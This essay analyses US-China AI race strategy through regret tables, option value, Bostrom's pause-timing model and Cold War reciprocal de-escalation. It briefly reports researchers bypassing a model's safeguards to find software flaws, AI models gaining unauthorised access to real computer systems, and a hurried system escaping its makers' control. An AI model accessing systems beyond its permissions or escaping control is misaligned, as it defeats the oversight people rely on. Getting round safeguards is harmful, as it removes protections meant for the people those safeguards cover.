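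Participants often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims quickly and to have an agreed way of working with AI companies before a crisis.

They disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. In the regret table, the first group thought r was large, while the second thought c was large.

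Every run began with the same intelligence report, so the exercise did not compare racing and restrained rivals. Yet the second group's advice makes most sense if China might be a conditional cooperator. Running the scenario again with a Chinese offer of mutual restraint, sincere in some runs and a trick in others, would test that advice directly.

In other exercises the main danger is an accident or misuse, and the rival's pace matters less. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency. The priorities that emerged were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. A further *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.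 The main needs in those exercises were monitoring, early warning and intelligence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members.

Rich Girven of RAND sees the exercises as a way to get feedback on policies that are still largely speculative. He also names a scenario called Cyber Surprise. For cyberattacks in particular, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend more such games, more AI expertise in government and stronger critical infrastructure.

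The exercises are good at showing what officials would lack in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about which strategy works, because they record what people recommended and nobody can observe what would have happened next. The results also depend on who plays the rival. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent may imitate Chinese attacks well, but a record of attacks contains few cases in which Beijing considered attacking and decided against it.

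### Assuming the worst

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends preparation, though its title sounds like an argument for maximin. Chorev and Predd point out that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take. They want officials to assess competing AI strategies with humility and to be ready to change course after a shock. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

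A government can prepare for the worst case without choosing its strategy as if that case were certain, just as a family can insure its house against fire without moving out. Maximin commits a government to one strategy, which is racing in the original regret table. Chorev and Predd's advice would suit a government whether it was racing, holding back or holding back on conditions.

Two officials could also both assume the worst and recommend opposite strategies, because it is unclear what the worst would be. One might assume that China will never slow down, which favours racing. The other might assume that a hurried project would lose control of the technology, which favours restraint if China might hold back as well.

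### Strategies that do not require winning

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller look for a strategy that would work even if the United States did not reach AGI first. They argue that expecting an overwhelming and permanent first-mover advantage drives countries into an all-out race. Their AGI Rideout strategy, the mix of resilience and military preparation described earlier, borrows from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to deter conflict while leaving decision-makers as many long-term options as possible.

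Michael Mazarr suggests something similar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, but his proposal requires more from the rival. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. If progress came in one large jump, staying roughly level would be much harder, and a promise not to attack would be harder to keep.

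Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can give a country a competitive advantage. He draws on Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If advanced AI causes frequent accidents, Jackson says, countries should compare its benefits minus the damage from accidents. A country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could then overtake the leader.

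An invented example shows how this might happen. Suppose each country gains 100 points a year once it has AGI, and the leader gets it two years earlier. Accidents lose the leader 40 points a year and the follower 20, so the leader nets 60 and the follower 80. Eight years after the leader gets AGI, each has 480 points, and from then on the follower is ahead.

The follower would never catch up if the leader used those two years to gain lasting control over it. Jackson intends his argument for the many futures between radical abundance and catastrophe. His four scenarios assume large benefits and vary the type and scale of the accidents, but not the rival's intentions. In a June 2026 RAND podcast, Mazarr made the related point that the countries that thrive may be those best able to handle the social shocks AI causes.

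### Measures that recur

Several measures recur across the studies. The last two columns of the table apply the reasoning of the regret tables to each measure and are not findings of the studies.

| Measure | Where it appears | If the rival races | If the rival would hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress at home and abroad | Sullivan and Feldman; Predd and colleagues; Shenk and colleagues; *Promoting Stability* | Useful: gives time to respond | Useful if false alarms are rare |
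| Make infrastructure and society more resilient | Frelinger and Mueller; Jackson; Smith and colleagues; Hodgson and colleagues | Useful: limits harm from attacks and accidents | Useful: accidents and criminals remain |
| Prepare responses before a crisis | Sullivan and Feldman; Smith and colleagues; Chorev and Predd | Useful: saves time | Useful if the plans do not start a race by themselves |
| Keep investing at the frontier | Sullivan and Feldman; *Promoting Stability* | Useful: avoids a large gap | Depends on the amount: too much could provoke a race |
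| Restrict chip exports | Sullivan and Feldman | Useful if China cannot replace the chips | Risky: a conditional cooperator may take them as racing |
| Agree on mutual restraint | Sullivan and Feldman; some participants in Two Moonshots | Fails against a committed racer | Useful if each side can check on the other |

The first three hold up best whether or not the rival races. The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because RAND researchers wrote most of them and several worked on more than one. Gregory Smith, for example, helped write the report on eight AGI futures and all three *Infinite Potential* reports. CFG, which is independent of RAND, also emphasises resilience, so the idea has some outside support.

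### Would anyone regret them?

Strictly defined, a no-regret measure leaves a country no worse off in any possible future than it would have been without the measure. Anything that costs money fails this test if nobody needs it in some possible future. Most people who use the phrase probably mean that the measure costs little and helps in many futures. Even that weaker claim is worth checking for resilience and intelligence, the measures that look safest.

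Resilience would be a waste of money in a world where AI caused few accidents and nobody used it to attack. It could do more harm by making racing feel safer. With the original invented payoffs, where r is 12 and c is 30, two governments that use minimax regret to choose between racing and restraint both choose restraint and get 70 each. If both become more resilient and c falls to 20, the same rule leads both to race and get 50 each, so reducing the danger leaves each of them 20 points worse off.

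Good monitoring would prevent this, because with it conditional restraint has the smallest maximum regret at either level of danger. But Mazarr's proposals for resilience include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that a rival cannot destroy it, which makes monitoring harder. A conditional cooperator that can no longer see whether the United States is holding back may decide that it isn't, and start racing. Strengthening hospitals and power grids carries much less of this risk, so a government might regret some resilience measures far more than others.

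Better intelligence may be less safe than it seems, because officials under pressure may act on a report they don't trust. In the earlier example with c at 30, a one in four chance of a false alarm raises the average regret against a restrained rival from 3 to 8. Two Moonshots suggests how a false alarm could do this damage. Some participants wanted to act faster than normal procedures allow, but someone following those procedures might have caught the mistake.

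A rival may also misread the intelligence effort. The satellite images and intercepts that would reassure Washington about a Chinese data centre would also help it plan an attack on one, and Beijing cannot easily tell which purpose they serve. "Low-regret" would therefore be a more accurate label for both measures, provided the government decides in advance how it will respond to a worrying report and tells its rival what the monitoring is for.

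## What can be undone: reversibility and the value of waiting

A government unsure of its rival's intentions can sometimes put off choosing between racing and restraint until it knows more. Waiting helps only if both choices are still open by then. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area, such as a forest. The planner can preserve the forest now and still fell it next year, but cannot undo the felling. They showed that a planner who compares only average payoffs will choose the irreversible option too often. Claude Henry independently published much the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

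The argument has two periods. Today the planner picks an option, and then news arrives. Someone who picked the reversible option can choose again in the light of the news, while someone who picked the irreversible one is stuck with it. If the news reveals the true state s, and p(s) is the probability of that state, the most that waiting can add is

the sum over s of [ p(s) × (the maximum over c of w(c, s)) ] − the maximum over c of [ the sum over s of p(s) × w(c, s) ].

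The first part takes the best option in each state and averages the results. The second takes the single option with the best average.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the chance to wait adds $173.

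The firm gains by waiting because the news will come within a year, it can still build then, and the year's lost sales cost less than the mistake it might avoid. The firm might do better to build at once if a competitor could take the whole market in the meantime, and a government in an AI race has to worry about a competitor like that.

### What it would be worth to know the rival

In the original regret table, with invented payoffs and c at 30, racing yields 46 on average and restraint 49 if the rival is equally likely to be a committed racer or a restrained rival. If the government knew which type it faced, it would race against the committed racer for a payoff of 40 and hold back against the restrained rival for a payoff of 70, averaging 55. Waiting to find out is therefore worth at most 6 points more than the 49 from restraint.

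The ceiling is the smaller of pr and (1 − p)(c − r), where p is the probability that the rival is a committed racer. It peaks at 7.2 points when p is 60 per cent, the break-even probability. An adviser who puts p at 20 per cent should value perfect knowledge at 2.4 points, and one who puts it at 70 per cent should value it at 5.4.

Real intelligence is worth less because it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a report on the rival is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever type the rival is. If the two types are equally likely, a government that follows the report gets 52 on average, a gain of 3. A report that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because a warning that the rival is racing raises the probability of a racer only to the break-even point, which gives the government no reason to change course.

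Waiting can also use up a lead. The table shows how much a free report adds at even odds if the government holds back until the report arrives and loses some points for starting late whenever it then switches to racing.

| How often the report is right | No loss from starting late | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

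A zero means the government should ignore the report and hold back anyway. Conditional restraint is one way to get this information. With perfect monitors and even odds, it yields 51 points, because monitoring and late starts take away 4 of the 6 points that knowing the rival's intentions would add.

Irreversibility also raises the break-even probability. Suppose that a race cannot be called off once begun, but that a government that holds back will soon learn its rival's type without loss and can then start racing, losing 5 points by the delay. Racing at once is now better only if the chance that the rival is a committed racer is above 78 per cent, up from 60.

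The same reasoning can favour racing. If a country could call off a race with a loss of 6 points, but could never recover a lost lead, it should start by racing whenever the chance that its rival is committed to racing is above one third. It would then slow down if the rival turned out to be restrained.

Racing is a poor way to learn a rival's intentions, because it makes a conditional cooperator look like a committed racer. Holding back is more informative if the rival can see it. Smaller steps can sometimes reveal something about those intentions at less risk.

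### Which choice is harder to undo

Both sides of the argument can point to losses that might be permanent.

| Choice | What could become permanent | What might keep it reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | A rival that would have held back builds a crash programme and stops trusting offers | State in advance what would make the country slow down |
| Racing | A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and copies spread | Keep the weights on guarded servers |
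| Racing | A hurried system escapes its makers' control | Test it in isolation and limit its access to other computers |
| Restraint | The rival's lead grows until nobody can catch up | Stay close behind the frontier |
| Restraint | Researchers leave for other countries or other work | Pay them to work on safety during the slowdown |
| Restraint | A temporary ban becomes permanent | Give it an end date |

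Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. Hostility can fade, and the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals after decades of building them up. Nobody can take back published model weights, even if relations improve. A country can pay to rehire researchers, but its ability to regain a lead depends on whether AI progress compounds.

They also differ in speed. A leak or an escape can do its damage in a day, whereas a lead usually shrinks over months, and a government can watch it happen. That favours a short period of restraint over a long one, especially if the lead is small. If American models are only two or three months ahead, as Graylin estimates, a six-month pause would use up the whole lead unless China paused too.

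Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but that catastrophic and irreversible risk should restrict which strategies they may consider at all. They could then weigh national advantage only among the strategies that remain. The rule works well when one option carries such a risk and another does not. It helps less if someone thinks that racing might end in extinction and restraint in permanent subjugation, because the rule could exclude both, and they would again have to compare probabilities.

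### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 the US government imposed a restriction on AI and lifted it within three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

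The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Over the next two weeks Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but stops more harmless requests. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

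The government suspended access to the models, then changed its mind when evidence arrived. It could do so because customers had used the models over the internet and had never held copies. This looks like an example of option value, but the government might have learned as much without the shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, already argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. A few days of joint testing before the letter went out could have settled that point.

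Lifting the order restored access but did not undo all its effects. According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the shutdown confirmed European fears that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI and gave other countries a reason to want their own AI. Fortune (2026) also found European businesses unsettled. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that prominent critics called the decision an own goal that pushed allies away, though trust between European and American cyber defenders survived. It also cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, where Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does.

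Anthropic's relationship with the government also changed. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and staff to help test them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the return to the status quo as uneasy because the government could turn the models off again.

The episode is only weak evidence about a national slowdown. The order interrupted the use of two finished models but did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from developing new ones. A government that halted development for a year would find it harder to restore.

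### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when to build superintelligence, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, building superintelligence at once would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent.

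Few people would choose to build at once if waiting made the operation safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting costs lives, because about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but safety work steadily lowers the risk. The best moment to launch is when another short delay would lose as many expected years of life as it saved. By then the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the initial risk is already below that level, the model favours launching immediately. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50 per cent.

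| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The optimal wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work achieves almost nothing, waiting means more people die without making AI much safer, and if it progresses very fast, it is soon finished.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work, so he expects rapid gains in safety for some months and slower gains after that. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

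Another version of the model, the one closest to an option-value argument, adds safety tests. The developer does not know how dangerous the system is and starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a new test, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The developer's best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. As Bostrom notes, the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

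Critics object most strongly to counting only people now alive. On that view, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone living, because later generations count for nothing. Many people also want their children to inherit a world they recognise, which a count of life-years does not capture. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

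The objection changes the results a great deal. Suppose the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives, and that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure) until a successful launch ends it. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and safety progress cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

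Other critics think the choice between superintelligence and death from old age is too narrow. Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait. The basic model also omits the possibility that people survive but are in the power of whoever controls the superintelligence, and that some of them are worse off than if they had died.

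Someone who cares about future generations also wants to pause when safety work achieves the most, so the case for pausing late does not depend entirely on Bostrom's ethics. But pausing late requires developers to contain the finished system while they study it, which may be difficult. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

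A late pause also depends on the rival. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the front-runner uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But a country that races to AGI against a conditional cooperator may have no lead to use when it gets there. If two countries are level, Bostrom suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. That brings back the problem of monitoring, at a time when a country would gain most from cheating.

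### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom also worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares the people in charge, who postpone the launch each time the date arrives, to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water.

Delay could continue indefinitely even if each decision were consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and can wait twenty years for a safer system. Twenty years later, their healthy, middle-aged replacements have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

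A government that fears cheating wants an agreement that covers every country and is strictly enforced. Those features would also make a pause harder to end, because no country outside it could carry on and show whether the fears behind the pause were justified. A looser agreement is easier to leave but protects less against a country that races in secret.

An end date would help. If a pause lapses after a year unless both countries renew it, supporters have to make the case for it again. But each country may use the year to prepare to speed up development once the pause ends. Bostrom notes that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, and that AI might advance explosively afterward. The countries could agree to resume in stages, with a limit on computing power that rises every few months.

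Pausing too early can also prevent a more useful pause later. If nothing seems to happen the first time, people may refuse to pause again when safety researchers have a dangerous system to study. For someone who expects only one chance to pause, option value is a reason to save that chance for later.

### Keeping cooperation available

Governments can preserve the option of cooperating even while they compete. A RAND paper of May 2026 starts from the premise that keeping future engagement with China possible serves American interests. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises the RAND paper as contingency planning, with five possible lines of effort. One can accept the premise without believing that China wants to cooperate now.

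A rough calculation shows why preparing now for later restraint could be worthwhile. In the regret table, mutual restraint is worth 30 points more to each country than mutual racing. If there is a one in ten chance that both governments will want restraint in a few years, and they could reach it only by preparing now, the preparations are worth up to 3 points to each country. A country would probably lose far less than that by drafting inspection rules and keeping a few officials in touch, but it could lose far more by sharing secrets about advanced models.

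Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is certain that China is a committed racer, learning more about its intentions has no value. If he is only 90 per cent sure, perfect knowledge of them would still be worth 1.8 points. His prediction could also come true if China is a conditional cooperator and the United States keeps racing.

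The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Bessent's remark but still wants the administration to discuss the pace of development with China. It proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a working group, and a definition of the kind of threat that would lead both countries to slow down. The definition would do the most to keep restraint possible, because without one the two governments would have to negotiate what counts as an emergency during the emergency.

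Such an option needs upkeep. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. A telephone line will still work after years without use, but the officials who know whom to call and whether to believe the answer may have left their jobs.

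## Small reciprocal steps as a test of the rival

A government can test how its rival would respond to restraint by showing a little and watching what the rival does. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed this idea into a Cold War strategy, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), and set it out in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

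Osgood noticed that each superpower copied the other's hostile moves, and he thought they might copy friendly ones too. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he pointed to Moscow's release early that year of the two surviving crew members of an American RB-47 spy plane, which Soviet fighters had shot down in 1960. President Kennedy then repeated that American U-2 spy flights had stopped, and newspaper editorials in both countries changed markedly. Osgood also suggested making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

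### Osgood's rules

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's book. Together with his advice on how to handle a hostile reply, they amount to the following procedure:

- *Announce the step.* The government says in public what it is about to do and that the step belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Before the announcement, the rival should not be able to predict what the step will be.
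- *Carry it out.* The government then does what it said, when it said it would. Osgood thought that a rival would misunderstand words until deeds made them clear.
- *Invite a reply without demanding one.* A suspicious rival will probably think any specific demand asks too much, as Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, explains.
- *Keep going.* If no reply comes, the government takes further small steps over a considerable time, in different fields and different parts of the world.
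- *Keep the ability to retaliate.* No step should endanger the country's security. If the rival does something hostile, the government responds firmly enough to show that it has not gone soft, but mildly enough to leave room for more steps.
- *Enlarge the steps if the rival answers.* The government takes bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

Osgood expanded the list to ten criteria in 1980 and, according to the nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood, put much more emphasis on protecting a country whose rival takes advantage of it.

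GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that Axelrod (2000) describes. A tit-for-tat player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. This works well between players who start on good terms. But if two countries are already racing and both play tit-for-tat, each keeps copying the other's racing. To stop this, one of them has to make a concession that the other has not earned, and a country following GRIT makes more than one. Such concessions are useful in an AI race because two conditional cooperators can easily mistake each other for committed racers.

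### Experiments with strangers

Psychologists tested GRIT by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) ran 30 rounds with 32 groups and 32 individuals, using four kinds of opponent. The first followed GRIT: it made a general statement of intent, announced each choice and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. The second also made announcements but used them to deceive. The third played tit-for-tat in silence, and the fourth cooperated half the time.

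GRIT drew more cooperation than the other three opponents, from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it, and the difference disappeared towards the end. GRIT therefore seems to have got people to cooperate sooner, but steady cooperation from any opponent eventually worked just as well. Because the tit-for-tat opponent made no announcements, it is hard to tell how much of GRIT's advantage came from its announcements and how much from its pattern of moves.

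A later experiment bears on the rule against making demands. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play 30 rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time at first and always in the last ten rounds. After round 10, some players received a note saying the opponent would cooperate if they did. Others received a note saying the opponent would cooperate because that was how both could get the most points. A third group received no note. Both notes helped, but the unconditional one helped more, especially in the last ten rounds, when players could most easily have taken advantage of the opponent.

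These players risked only points in a game, and the experimenters wanted to know how to get people to cooperate. A government choosing an AI strategy has a harder problem because it also needs to know whether a rival that reciprocates is sincere.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while the two sides worked on a treaty. The Soviet Union turned off its radio jammers so its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in its main newspapers. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech and completed a test ban treaty within a month and a half. In the following months,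 Bunn recounts, both announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear weapons material, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. They did not negotiate these cuts in detail, and nobody verified them.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode the Kennedy experiment and thought it had succeeded almost too well. The Soviet Union began making its own offers, which Washington had to match to keep the thaw going. By autumn the administration worried that public hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting bitterly, and an election was approaching, so the process stalled. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

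Kennedy was probably not following Osgood. The Belfer Center article describes him as familiar with the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, in one case as a copy sent in by a man in Ann Arbor. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Osgood's theory could still explain why the speech worked.

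A bigger problem is that both leaders had just come close to nuclear war and had good reason to reduce tension. Moscow also liked the offer. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, notes that the Soviet Union had been the first to urge a test ban, and that Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviets informally before the speech. The treaty still let both countries test underground. Khrushchev's reply was therefore good evidence that he wanted less tension, but much weaker evidence that he would have accepted a limit that hurt Soviet interests.

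### Cutting weapons without a treaty

The largest exchange of this kind came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two thirds. Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched the offer eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's pledge after the Soviet Union collapsed. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit these announcements with reducing tactical weapons by at least 25,000, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved.

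The two sides never exchanged baseline figures or let each other's inspectors check the cuts. They soon found they disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The Americans took it to mean somewhere far from the missile and aircraft bases, while the Russians counted any store under a particular department of the defence ministry, including some at naval bases. In 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound, though it apparently went on cutting and finished two or three years later. In 2018 it said the initiatives remained "fully relevant".

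Sokov and Potter judge the initiatives a success, and they did succeed in reducing weapons. They were a weaker test of intentions, because both governments wanted to get rid of many of these weapons anyway. Both feared that Moscow would lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union fell apart, and an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons. When President Obama proposed in 2013 that both countries cut their strategic warheads by about a third through a joint declaration, Russia refused to consider it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Informal steps seem to work best when the rival already has its own reasons to take them.

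### Four decades of replies

Famous episodes may be unrepresentative, so some political scientists have studied long records of how countries treat each other. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) analysed friendly and hostile acts among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used vector autoregression, which estimates how much one country's behaviour helps predict another's in the next period, after accounting for how each was already behaving. They found that the three countries did reciprocate and that relations had improved in the decades before the book appeared, despite repeated partial setbacks. They also examined six initiatives in detail, including President Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's nuclear testing moratorium in 1985.

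Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, described the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Routine is a good reason to follow Osgood's advice to keep making gestures, because a ministry that repeats what it did last year may not respond to a single one.

Reciprocity alone does not bring lasting cooperation, however, because countries reciprocate hostility too. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) studied 12 pairs of countries and found that nearly all those in sustained conflict reciprocated. Reciprocity did not predict which pairs would become more cooperative. Long-term cooperation grew only where countries responded to each other or to the United States, but such responses did not always produce it.

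### Steps that a racer would not copy

A committed racer can profit by looking friendly, so a friendly reply may not show that a rival is trustworthy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, addresses this problem with a theory of costly signals. Trustworthy countries can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. A step then distinguishes the two if it is too risky for an untrustworthy country to copy.

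The invented payoffs in the original regret table, where r is 12 and c is 30, give an example. Suppose this country will hold back if the rival makes a certain concession and will race if it does not. A rival that intends to race gets 52 if this country holds back and 40 if it races, so it gains 12 points by deceiving this country. A rival that would rather hold back gets 70 from mutual restraint and 40 from mutual racing, so it gains 30 by earning this country's trust. If the concession reduces the rival's payoff by 20 points, only the second rival will make it. In general, a concession separates the two kinds of rival only if the loss is larger than r and smaller than c, and no such concession exists if r is larger than c.

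Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe one school of thought that holds that countries must assume the worst about each other, and another that holds that well-meaning countries can always find a signal that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to send. The second school is right in this example, but only because the danger is larger than the first-mover reward.

The test needs a smaller step when the rival distrusts this country. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance that this country will respond by holding back, the concession is worth 6 points to a racer and 15 to a cooperator. A loss of 20 would then deter both, while a loss of 10 would deter only the racer.

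Osgood's steps are small to keep them safe, but this also makes it easy for a racer to copy them and pass as a cooperator. One solution is to require a series of steps that would together lose a racer more than it could gain. If each of three steps loses the rival 5 points and this country waits for all three before holding back, a racer that looks ahead will not start, because it would lose 15 points to gain 12. Another solution is to choose steps that hurt a racer much more than a cooperator. Letting inspectors into a data centre may do little harm to a country with nothing to hide, but it would expose a secret project there.

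### What three answers are worth

Before taking the first step, a government can estimate how much it would learn from the rival's responses. Suppose a conditional cooperator reciprocates each step with a probability of 0.8, because even a willing government is sometimes slow or divided, and a committed racer reciprocates with a probability of 0.3 to look like a cooperator. Each reciprocal step multiplies the odds that the rival is a cooperator by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If the rounds are independent, three reciprocal steps multiply the odds by about 19.

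The table gives the chance that the rival is a cooperator after three answered steps, for advisers with different starting beliefs. All the rates are invented.

| How racers imitate | Started at 20% | Started at 50% | Started at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance at each step | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 70% chance at each step | 27% | 60% | 86% |

If c is 30 and the rival is either a conditional cooperator or a committed racer, restraint has a higher expected payoff than racing when the chance of a cooperator is above 29 per cent. Advisers whose initial estimates of that chance ranged from 20 to 80 per cent could not agree on a strategy. After three answers in the first row, their lowest estimate is 83 per cent, so they can agree on restraint. In the second row, their estimates range from 27 to 86 per cent, so they still cannot agree.

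The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A racer might decide at the outset whether to play along and stick to that decision. If cooperators do the same, three answers provide no more evidence than one, and the range of 20 to 80 per cent moves only to between 40 and 91 per cent. Later steps provide new evidence only if they require something that a racer would find harder to give.

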